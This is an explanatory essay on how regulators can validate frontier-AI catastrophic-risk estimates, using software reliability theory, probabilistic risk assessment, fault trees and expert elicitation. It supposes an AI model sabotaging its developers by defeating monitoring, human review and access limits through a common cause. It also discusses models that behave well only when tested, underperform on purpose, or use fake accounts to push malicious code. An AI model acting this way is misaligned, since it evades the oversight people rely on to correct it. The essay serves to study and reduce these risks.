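# How to validate catastrophic-risk estimates for frontier AI when no experiment can test them

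## Why these estimates cannot be tested, and what acceptance means

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, publish risk estimates for their models. A risk estimate is a stated probability, range or verbal rating for a defined harm over a defined period. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that the previous rating was "very low" and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as grounds for the change.

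A regulator deciding whether to rely on that rating can read the argument, question the people who wrote it and ask for their data, but it cannot watch the models for long enough to see whether "low" is right. The rules don't help much either. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts.

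A word such as "low" also needs a number before anyone can calculate with it. What follows assumes that the regulator reads "low" as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. That figure is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic.

### What a clean record can show

If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no events occur, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability equals 5 percent, the conventional threshold for a surprising result. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

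To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator therefore needs about 30,000 event-free years (29,956 without the approximation). Ten event-free years are consistent with any annual probability up to about 26 percent, so they cannot distinguish a low risk from one that makes a catastrophe within the next three years more likely than not.

The bound shows only how low a risk the record can support, and the actual risk may well be a thousand times smaller. The rule also assumes that every year carries the same probability and that the years are independent. A pump manufacturer can collect 30,000 pump-years by running a thousand pumps for thirty years, but an assessor of world-scale accidents has only one world to observe. Running thousands of copies of one AI model adds little evidence, because the copies share any fault the model has. And a test that ran until the first failure would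 cause the harm that the estimate is supposed to help prevent.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most quoted safety target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes this target look reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure. The target formally excluded software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software met a standard of that kind.

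Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to measure such software's reliability by testing alone. They took a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running ten copies until the first failure would take 114,000 years, and running ten thousand would take 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Even then, the test would produce only one observed failure, which is too little for a reliable statistical conclusion.

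Repairing faults as they appear improves a program, and engineers use reliability growth models to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. Even assuming the models fit perfectly down to the required failure rate, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing becomes manageable if a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can feed them in quickly. It would take about 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. This exception does not cover digital flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

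Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will survive a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another *t*₀ hours, so an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours must first see 10⁹ hours without a failure.

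The result is relevant to AI because observers usually do have a prior opinion. In another of their examples, the assessor wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. That assessor has to believe in the million hours before the test starts, because a thousand hours without a failure barely change the estimate. Readers of the estimate therefore need to know what that prior belief is based on.

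One possible source of evidence is the record of the people and methods that built the system. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. A developer who argues from the good behaviour of earlier AI models is making this kind of inference, and must also show that the new model resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof is another source, but a proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining the sources strengthens the evidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the requirement.

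Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message still held, with some changes of detail. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt had moved to the test equipment, particularly the "oracle", which decides whether each output was correct. They also said they had never proposed a fixed ceiling on the reliability that can be claimed, although other writers commonly credited them with one, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The claim one can support depends on the system and the evidence, and it always comes with a level of confidence that it is true. An assessor might hold the claim "the risk is below 1 in 10,000" with 95 percent confidence or with 60, and a verbal rating alone can hide which.

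Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think instead that it is infeasible to establish probabilities for design faults, and that demanding them tempts engineers to delude themselves. This is a serious worry, because a guess can be made to look precise. But the people who would drop the numbers still want better engineering practice, and calling one practice better than another means that systems which pass it will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies. A probabilistic argument may show how little ground there is for confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini count that as a benefit of the approach.

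### Questions that science can pose but not answer

In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called such problems trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact, stated in the language of science, that science cannot answer. His first example was radiation, for which standard-setters had accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirems for a suitably chosen segment of the population. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 percent confidence, or 195 million at 60 percent.

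Weinberg's other example is closer to AI. Engineers had calculated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check this directly, one could run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years and would expect one accident if the figure were right. (By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no higher than this would take three times as long, without any accident.) Weinberg also distrusted the calculation because nobody had proved that its list of ways a reactor could fail was complete.

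The same problem often contains some questions that can be answered and others that cannot. Everyone agrees that a reactor accident would be catastrophic if all the safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped and no other safeguard worked, but well-qualified people disagree about whether all the rods can ever fail together. AI risk estimates also involve both kinds of question. A laboratory can measure how often a monitoring program catches sabotage that testers have planted, but it has no comparable way to measure how often a future model will attempt sabotage of a kind that no tester thought of.

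A correspondent in the journal *Minerva*, in a piece also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, thought that Weinberg had confused questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions that they cannot answer yet. Better methods for inspecting a model's inner workings might one day turn the question of hidden aims into an ordinary research problem, but no method will supply 30,000 years of observation by next spring.

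Weinberg asked experts above all to say where the science stops. But in the dispute over low-level radiation, he complained, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

### What frontier AI adds

Reactor engineers could at least start from failure statistics for many of their transistors, ion chambers and control-rod bearings, which manufacturers had tested. Frontier AI has produced incidents but no catastrophe, so there is no base rate to start from. Few of its "parts" have a known failure rate either. For example, there is no known failure rate for a model's disposition to be honest.

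The AI system also changes while people are assessing it. Littlewood and Strigini observed that each repair to a program may introduce a new fault, so an assessor who needs high confidence has to start accumulating failure-free running again. A newly trained model is a much larger change than a repair. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, after the developer's report came out in August. The review concerns models as they stood on 15 July, nearly four months earlier, which is quick for an outside review but a long time in the life of a frontier model. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

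Weinberg's worry about incomplete lists applies more strongly to a general-purpose system such as a language model, because people find new uses for it every day, whereas a reactor has a limited number. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that evaluators can only test for the dangers they have thought of, and that a model trained on material very different from a human education may find ones they missed.

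They also point out that even tests covering the right danger can establish only a minimum for a model's abilities, not a maximum. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. A failure shows much less, because better prompting or supporting software might have brought the ability out. In their example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software flaws in one security benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when given several tries.

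Every statistical argument above depends on the test resembling real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. Unlike flight software, which cannot tell a simulator from a flight, a language model might behave well only because it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model could also deliberately perform badly on a test for dangerous skills. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of being tested among the limitations of its own assessment. The problem has already made results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a safety test because of improved training or because they knew that it was a test. If they behaved better because they knew, more testing of the same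 kind would not have provided better evidence about their behaviour in real use.

### From estimate to acceptance

Analysts cannot get the probability of a catastrophe from observation, so they estimate it by other means. The main tool is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines them. The explicit structure of scenarios and numbers is called a risk model. Where data for an event are missing, analysts use expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. One measure of these experts' skill is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Nobody can measure calibration on catastrophes that have not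 happened. Another tool is independent peer review, an examination of the analysis by qualified people who did not produce it and do not gain from its conclusion.

These tools serve different kinds of checking, which are easy to confuse. A toy risk model helps distinguish them. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting serious sabotage in a given year, monitoring has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the attempt, and the remaining safeguards then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The product is 1 in 10,000, which is the regulator's figure for "low".

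Verification means checking that the analysts did the calculation correctly, for example that they multiplied the right numbers and copied the result into the summary accurately. In June 2026 Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026), a document that describes new models and their tests, because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body of the text gave it as "very low". The correction made the document consistent but did not establish which rating was true.

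Validation means checking whether the risk model represents the world well enough. In the toy case, the obvious place to look for an error is the pair of safeguards. If whatever defeats the monitoring always defeats the other safeguard too, the third factor is 1 and the answer becomes 1 in 1,000, even though the arithmetic was correct. Littlewood and Strigini define validating as gaining confidence that a system has reached its goal. That definition suits AI too, because nobody can validate the final figure by comparing it with an outcome. Reviewers can test some of the inputs, challenge the model's structure and look for missing scenarios, and the results can raise or lower their confidence in the estimate.

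Acceptance is a decision by a responsible body to rely on an estimate for a stated purpose. It requires less than showing that the estimate is true, and authorities have often accepted what they could not validate. In Weinberg's account, American licensing boards for reactors had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety, a standard that leaves room for judgement. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computing, recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although its head of avionics, Brian Perry, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The guidance for certifying avionics software asked for good development practice and documentation instead of numerical limits on software errors, because its drafters found no sufficiently trustworthy method for setting such limits.

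Littlewood and Strigini thought this unsatisfactory, because it keeps a very strict requirement and then certifies systems on evidence that cannot show they meet it. They preferred to avoid needing a failure rate too low to demonstrate. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so designers who needed more safety had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms. Similarly, a regulator can accept an AI developer's estimate of "low" risk for a use in which the consequences would be tolerable even if the true risk were much higher.

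## Breaking the estimate into parts and testing those that can be tested

A regulator needs to know what a rating of "low" covers before accepting it, even for a limited purpose. Two reviewers may agree that the risk is low while one is thinking of a long power cut and the other of a pandemic. The rating becomes a claim that someone can check when it specifies the harm, the period, the systems covered and the safeguards assumed.

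The regulator can define the harm using the threshold in California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The period here is one year, to match the illustrative figure of 1 in 10,000. The regulator needs to specify the systems' tools and access, because a language model with tools and access to a company's servers can do things that the model alone cannot. It also needs to name the safeguards, so that everyone can tell when one is missing.

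The claim might then be that, provided monitoring, human review and access limits all operate as described, there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that models A and B, including copies used inside the company, will cause harm above that line during 2027 by acting against their developers' intentions. Nobody can test this claim directly either, but reviewers can now recognise some ways it could fail. For instance, the estimate no longer applies if the company drops human review in March. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends numerical predictions for the same reason. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers know to re-examine the model, whereas a predicted "significant" rise is much harder to refute.

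### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forward from something going wrong. The analyst picks an initiating event, estimates how likely it is, and lists the safeguards in the order they would come into play. At each safeguard the path splits into success and failure, and each branch gets a probability that depends on what has already happened on that path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome, and adding up the paths that end in harm gives the total probability of harm.

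In a fuller version of the toy risk model, an AI model has a 1 in 10 chance of attempting serious sabotage in a given year, and each of the three safeguards against sabotage fails 1 time in 10.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops the attempt | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Monitoring fails, human review stops it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Both fail, access limits stop it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
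| All three fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The four rows add up to 0.1, the probability of an attempt, so the analyst has not dropped a branch. The last row is the regulator's figure of 1 in 10,000.

A fault tree works backward from the harm, which engineers call the top event. The analyst writes down what would have to happen immediately before it, then what would have to happen before that, and stops at events that someone can estimate. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that every event below it must occur, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough, so the probability for independent events is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…. The finished tree also shows the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. If a cut set has only one member, that failure alone can cause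 the whole accident. The first large study to use both fault trees and event trees was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400).

### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Once an attempt is under way, the three safeguards together fail 1 time in 1,000, but only if they fail independently. Now suppose that a common cause, a single fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once, is present 1 time in 100. A stolen administrator account might let the AI model switch off the monitoring, approve its own work and lift its access limits. In the fault tree, this adds an OR gate just below the top event, because the harm occurs if the common cause is present or if all three safeguards fail separately:

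0.01 + 0.99 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01099, or about 1 in 90.

With a 1 in 10 chance of an attempt, the annual risk is now about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the regulator's limit.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because the common cause raises each safeguard's failure rate only from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, and distinguishing those figures takes more than 4,000 trials. The common cause has a much larger effect on failure rates after a first failure. If monitoring has failed, human review fails 18 percent of the time, and if both have failed, the access limits fail 55 percent of the time. An analyst who fills in an event tree from separate tests gets 1 in 1,000, whereas using these conditional rates gives the right answer, since 0.109 × 0.18 × 0.55 is again about 1 in 90.

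Testing the safeguards together takes much less work. By the rule of three, 300 planted attempts without a complete failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100, which is enough to reject 1 in 90. But the planted attempts must be able to trigger the common cause. If no tester thinks of stealing an administrator account, 300 clean runs provide no evidence about that route.

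The evidence behind a risk model can also have a common cause of error. Murray and colleagues point to tests that fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, the weakness that Barnett and Thiergart described. Such a failure would lower every estimate based on those tests. Murray and colleagues' risk models do not yet include the probability of this failure, but they expect it to matter more than any other parameter once risk models do.

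### SaferAI's method and its nine cyber models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has applied this kind of decomposition to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The methodology paper sets out six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carry them out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The first step is to choose scenarios. In the team's example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. These range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state, and include data theft, the sale of stolen logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. Ransomware and sabotage each have separate models for small and large targets.

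In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. The analysts then break the probability of success down by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds (an AND gate), and experts estimate the probability of each tactic succeeding on the assumption that the preceding one worked.

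The third step is a baseline without AI, which the analysts build from police, government and industry data. This takes considerable judgement. For example, the model of ransomware attacks on small firms needed the number of relevant criminal groups, which nobody had counted. The analysts assumed that eight large ransomware operations had 700 affiliates between them, and that about 200 of these were ten-person teams. They then assumed that 40 percent of the teams attacked firms of the right size, that 40 percent of those both encrypted and stole data, and that 29 percent of the remainder broke in through a software flaw. This gave an estimate of about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Every factor has a published source or a stated reason, so critics can challenge any of them.

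Fourth, the analysts choose indicators that they can measure in an AI system. They used two sets of test tasks, Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. Fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For the risk model of ransomware attacks on small firms, nine cybersecurity experts each gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revised them after a discussion. Consulting experts this way takes weeks or months, so for the other eight risk models the analysts used estimates from language models playing the part of experts.

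The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Using only one expert per run prevents an optimist's estimates for some factors from offsetting a pessimist's estimates for others. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible annual losses.

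The only measurements of AI systems were their scores on the two sets of tasks. The best results at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench, and neither benchmark covers social engineering, which several of the attacks depend on. The link between those scores and real attacks was based entirely on judgement.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI able to solve every task raised it further. No single factor drove the increase in every model. For the ransomware model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, more than ten times as large at some capability levels. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

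In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the apparent fall in risk may come partly from the method. The simulated experts argued that current AI would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The distribution that the team used for quantities has a mean of (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6. With a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10 and the calculated risk falls by about a quarter. Reviewers could find this only because the ranges and reasons were on record, rather than just a rating of "low".

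### Two other ways to build the model

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI with a method that prioritizes coverage. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. They ask how each could cause harm through competence or incompetence, and trace the routes to harm forward and backward. The likelihood of a scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that the misuse leads to harm. Assessors place their estimates in bands that span orders of magnitude and record the assumptions behind them.

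Bands suit the quality of the evidence, since few people could defend choosing 1 in 3,000 over 1 in 4,000. But a safeguard that halves a risk may leave it in the same band. Murray and colleagues consider the method systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. SaferAI instead studies a few scenarios closely.

The third approach, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but builds them around single attack chains. The network in this paper covers the wider system, including defences, and is meant to estimate whether a threat has crossed a line at which a regulator would act, for example by ordering an audit.

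A network is useful because evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others. In the safeguard example, the common cause starts with a probability of 1 percent. This rises to 9 percent if monitoring misses an attempt, and to 50 percent if human review misses it as well. An operator who sees two safeguards fail should therefore stop trusting the third. But a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

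The three approaches suit different purposes. A broad classification helps in looking for forgotten hazards, a detailed chain shows which step to defend, and a network suits evidence that arrives over time. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models. Their comparison is not independent, however, because each approach's first-named author helped write it.

### Testing single links

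Some steps in a risk model concern ordinary events, so researchers can test them even though they cannot test the overall estimate. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. One method is the uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system's help and others attempt it without. Researchers should compare the trial's result with the model's estimate for that step before using the result as an input, because afterwards the two will match whether or not the original estimate was accurate.

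Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 20 to 40 percent. Researchers recruit 200 novices and give half of them the AI system. If 20 of the 100 without it succeed and 25 of the 100 with it, the measured gain is 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −7 to +17. The assumed gain of 20 points lies outside that interval, so the estimate for that step needs to come down. The trial does not reduce the uncertainty about the other steps, and its interval does not reflect that uncertainty.

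Murray and colleagues also want to register their predictions before such trials begin, so that nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the results. They have identified another prediction that companies tracking cybercrime could check. One of their models implies that once AI systems solve all of BountyBench, the number of double-extortion ransomware attacks (which both encrypt and steal data) per criminal group will rise substantially. If no rise followed, that would count against the model. A rise would be weaker evidence in its favour, because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time and it is hard to tell which caused it.

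Trials cannot test every link. No one can recruit a leading state's intelligence service for a controlled experiment, as the cyber paper acknowledges. Trials can measure only AI systems that exist, and their results become outdated. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a research organisation, published in 2024. Teams playing malicious groups planned biological attacks, some with the help of a language model, and the model made little difference. This is evidence about the models of that time, but it does not rule out that a model released in 2026 would help more.

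An easier check is to test the reviewers. Before an expert reviewed the probabilities in one of SaferAI's cyber models, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is better than no check, but the sample is tiny, so the result is consistent with a reviewer who spots as few as 37 percent of such errors. The exercise is also unlikely to reveal mistakes that the expert and the modellers share.

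### Finding the inputs that matter

Because trials are expensive, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to decide which links to test, changing one input at a time and recalculating the estimate. In the safeguard example, doubling the failure rate of one safeguard from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 raises the joint failure rate only from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 83, while doubling the probability of the common cause raises it to 1 in 48. A laboratory with money for one more study should therefore use it to look for common causes.

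When an estimate simply multiplies its factors, as SaferAI's does, doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the proportionally widest range matters most. The number of ransomware groups runs from 1 to 40, a fortyfold range, while the number of attempts per group runs from 75 to 500, less than sevenfold. Better data on the number of groups would therefore narrow the total more. Murray and colleagues ran a formal version of this analysis on all nine models and found that the four main factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so a good study of any one factor would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

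The team also calculated how much each factor contributes to an increase in risk, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For a product, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. If AI doubles the number of attackers, raises attempts by half, triples the success rate and leaves damage unchanged, the total rises ninefold, and the success rate accounts for half of that increase on the logarithmic scale (ln 3/ln 9).

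Some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted to treat stable results in these sensitivity analyses as a sign of quality. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. It may still be wrong, because sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already in the model.

Every input also rests on assumptions that may become outdated. The workshop participants recommended keeping a log of each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident people are in it, so that maintainers know what to revisit when new information comes in. Some entries for SaferAI's cyber models might look like this. The first two columns come from the cyber paper and the third is illustrative.

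| Assumption | Basis | What should retire it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the baseline gain nothing from AI | Most of the data predate widespread criminal use of AI | Incident data from periods when attackers were already using it |
| Attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities | Reports that people still get round safeguards | Trials in which safeguards withstand determined attackers |
| Defenders do not improve | Attackers probably adopt AI sooner | Measured falls in the success rate of attacks |
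| The best AI solves 12.5 percent of BountyBench | Scores available in October 2025 | Any higher score |

The participants generally preferred updating estimates when the evidence changes rather than on fixed dates. A stronger AI model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption would each be a reason to recalculate. For frontier AI, this could mean recalculating several times a year, and the participants doubted that the field has the staff to do that.

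### What is missing from the model

The workshop revealed three weaknesses that better data will not easily fix. The first is that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, when some are probably correlated. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so several steps of an attack become easier together. SaferAI's models partly account for this, because the experts estimate several steps for the same level of AI ability. But the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks should attract more criminals. Modelling every such link soon becomes unmanageable, because each pair of parameters needs its own estimate and the number of pairs grows from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty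 about those extra estimates can cancel the benefit of including them.

The second weakness is that the diagram may leave out scenarios, the problem that made Weinberg distrust the reactor figures. An engineer can add a "leak" term to an OR gate, which is the probability that the harm occurs by a route not in the diagram. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity and acknowledges that it has not included every route. A nonzero value would be more candid but hardly better supported. If the listed routes add up to 1 in 10,000 and the analyst guesses 1 in 1,000 for everything else, the guess makes up more than 90% of the total.

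Carpenter and colleagues go further, arguing that analysts cannot sensibly assign probabilities to events that nobody has imagined. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and propose a routine for moving events out of the last group. One team writes detailed scenarios, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost, and then both teams repeat the process. American terrorism insurers already do part of this. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. This routine would lengthen the list of imagined catastrophes, and might also calm fears about those that turn out to need a long chain of unlikely events, but it cannot show when the list is complete.

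The third weakness, which follows from the second, is that the total may be too high or too low. If the listed scenarios have the right probabilities, omitting others can only make the total too low, which is why workshop participants suggested reading many current results as lower bounds. But SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

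If a total is a lower bound, the regulator can use it to refute a claim of low risk but not to confirm one. A total of 1 in 900 from the listed scenarios would refute the claim of 1 in 10,000, but a total of 1 in 20,000 would not confirm it, because unlisted scenarios could add more risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) surveyed five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the outcomes they consider unacceptable. A guarantee that holds whatever the cause does not require a complete list of causes. Such guarantees are hard to provide for current AI models, because their inner workings are produced by training rather than specified by engineers.

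### Whether a partial model can still rank safeguards

In defence of risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues reasonably argue that two models may give different estimates of the total damage but still rank safeguards in the same order of effectiveness, and that a developer with a limited budget mainly needs the ranking. The cyber paper likewise recommends using its results to set priorities but advises against relying on the exact figures.

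The safeguard example shows how the reply can fail, because omitting the common cause changes the ranking as well as the total. In a model without the common cause, adding a fourth safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 cuts the joint failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which looks very worthwhile. If the model includes a common cause that can also defeat the new safeguard, the rate falls only from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 99. Halving the probability of the common cause instead would reduce the rate to 1 in 167, but an analyst using the first model would never consider that option.

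Missing scenarios can also make the weaker safeguard look better. Suppose the listed scenarios carry one unit of risk and the unlisted ones three. Safeguard A removes half of the listed risk and none of the rest, while safeguard B removes 30 percent of both. A risk model that covers only the listed scenarios ranks A higher, with 0.5 units removed against 0.3, even though B removes 1.2 units of the total risk and A only 0.5. Such a partial model will tend to make broad measures, such as keeping a dangerous AI model away from criminals altogether, look worse than they are, and measures against one well-studied attack look better. The distortion grows if attackers switch methods when one is blocked.

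A ranking of safeguards is therefore most reliable when they act on the same step, since whatever is missing from the estimate probably affects them alike, or when one leads by a wide margin. For other comparisons, analysts can recalculate the ranking with a common cause added, with a different structure and with a generous allowance for unlisted scenarios, and trust only the parts that stay the same. SaferAI's results suggest that some parts would change. Gaining initial access to a network was among the steps that AI helped most in many of the models, but in others its contribution was negative, perhaps because of the same narrow ranges that lowered the estimates for espionage.

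## Choosing experts and eliciting their probabilities

The total risk in the safeguard example depended mainly on the probability of the common cause, which no test can fully establish. The regulator therefore has to ask people to estimate it, and the answer will depend on which people it asks and how it asks them.

### From the question to the record

Experts who interpret a question differently will disagree without knowing why, so the wording should be settled before they give probabilities. "How likely is a common failure?" doesn't specify the period, the model or what counts as a failure. A better version is "If model A makes a serious attempt at sabotage during 2027, what is the probability that one fault defeats all three safeguards?" Decision analysts check wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen. If the clairvoyant would still have to ask what a phrase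 means, the question needs more work. The version above still needs a definition of "serious".

The panel needs people who know how the AI model behaves, people who defend company servers and people who break into them professionally. They also need separate roles, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already defines for studies of earthquake hazards. The NRC based its rules on the work of a 1990s committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* distinguish resource experts, who present data without taking sides, from proponent experts, who argue for a particular model. Evaluators weigh what both have said and supply the probabilities. The engineer who designed the monitoring system can explain and defend it, but can serve as an evaluator only if they stop defending it and assess it as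 critically as they would anyone else's design.

All evaluators then receive the same evidence. If only one of them has read a confidential incident log, part of their disagreement comes from unequal access to evidence.

Training covers how probabilities work and how people misjudge them. The NRC lists overconfidence, which makes ranges too narrow, and anchoring, which keeps estimates too close to a number the expert has already seen. Experts also overestimate the probability of events that are recent or dramatic, or that make a good story, and they forget the unstated conditions behind their estimates. The NRC considers awareness of these biases the most effective remedy. That seems optimistic, since psychologists have found that warnings alone often do little to reduce overconfidence, and the NRC's own rules go well beyond warnings.

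The facilitator asks for a range before a best guess, because an expert who starts from "1 in 100" tends to build a narrow range around it. Having to explain first how the figure could be very low or very high makes the expert consider both cases before choosing. In one common sequence, the expert gives the lowest plausible value (say, 1 in 1,000), the highest (1 in 20), a best guess (1 in 100), and their confidence that the range contains the right answer (60 percent).

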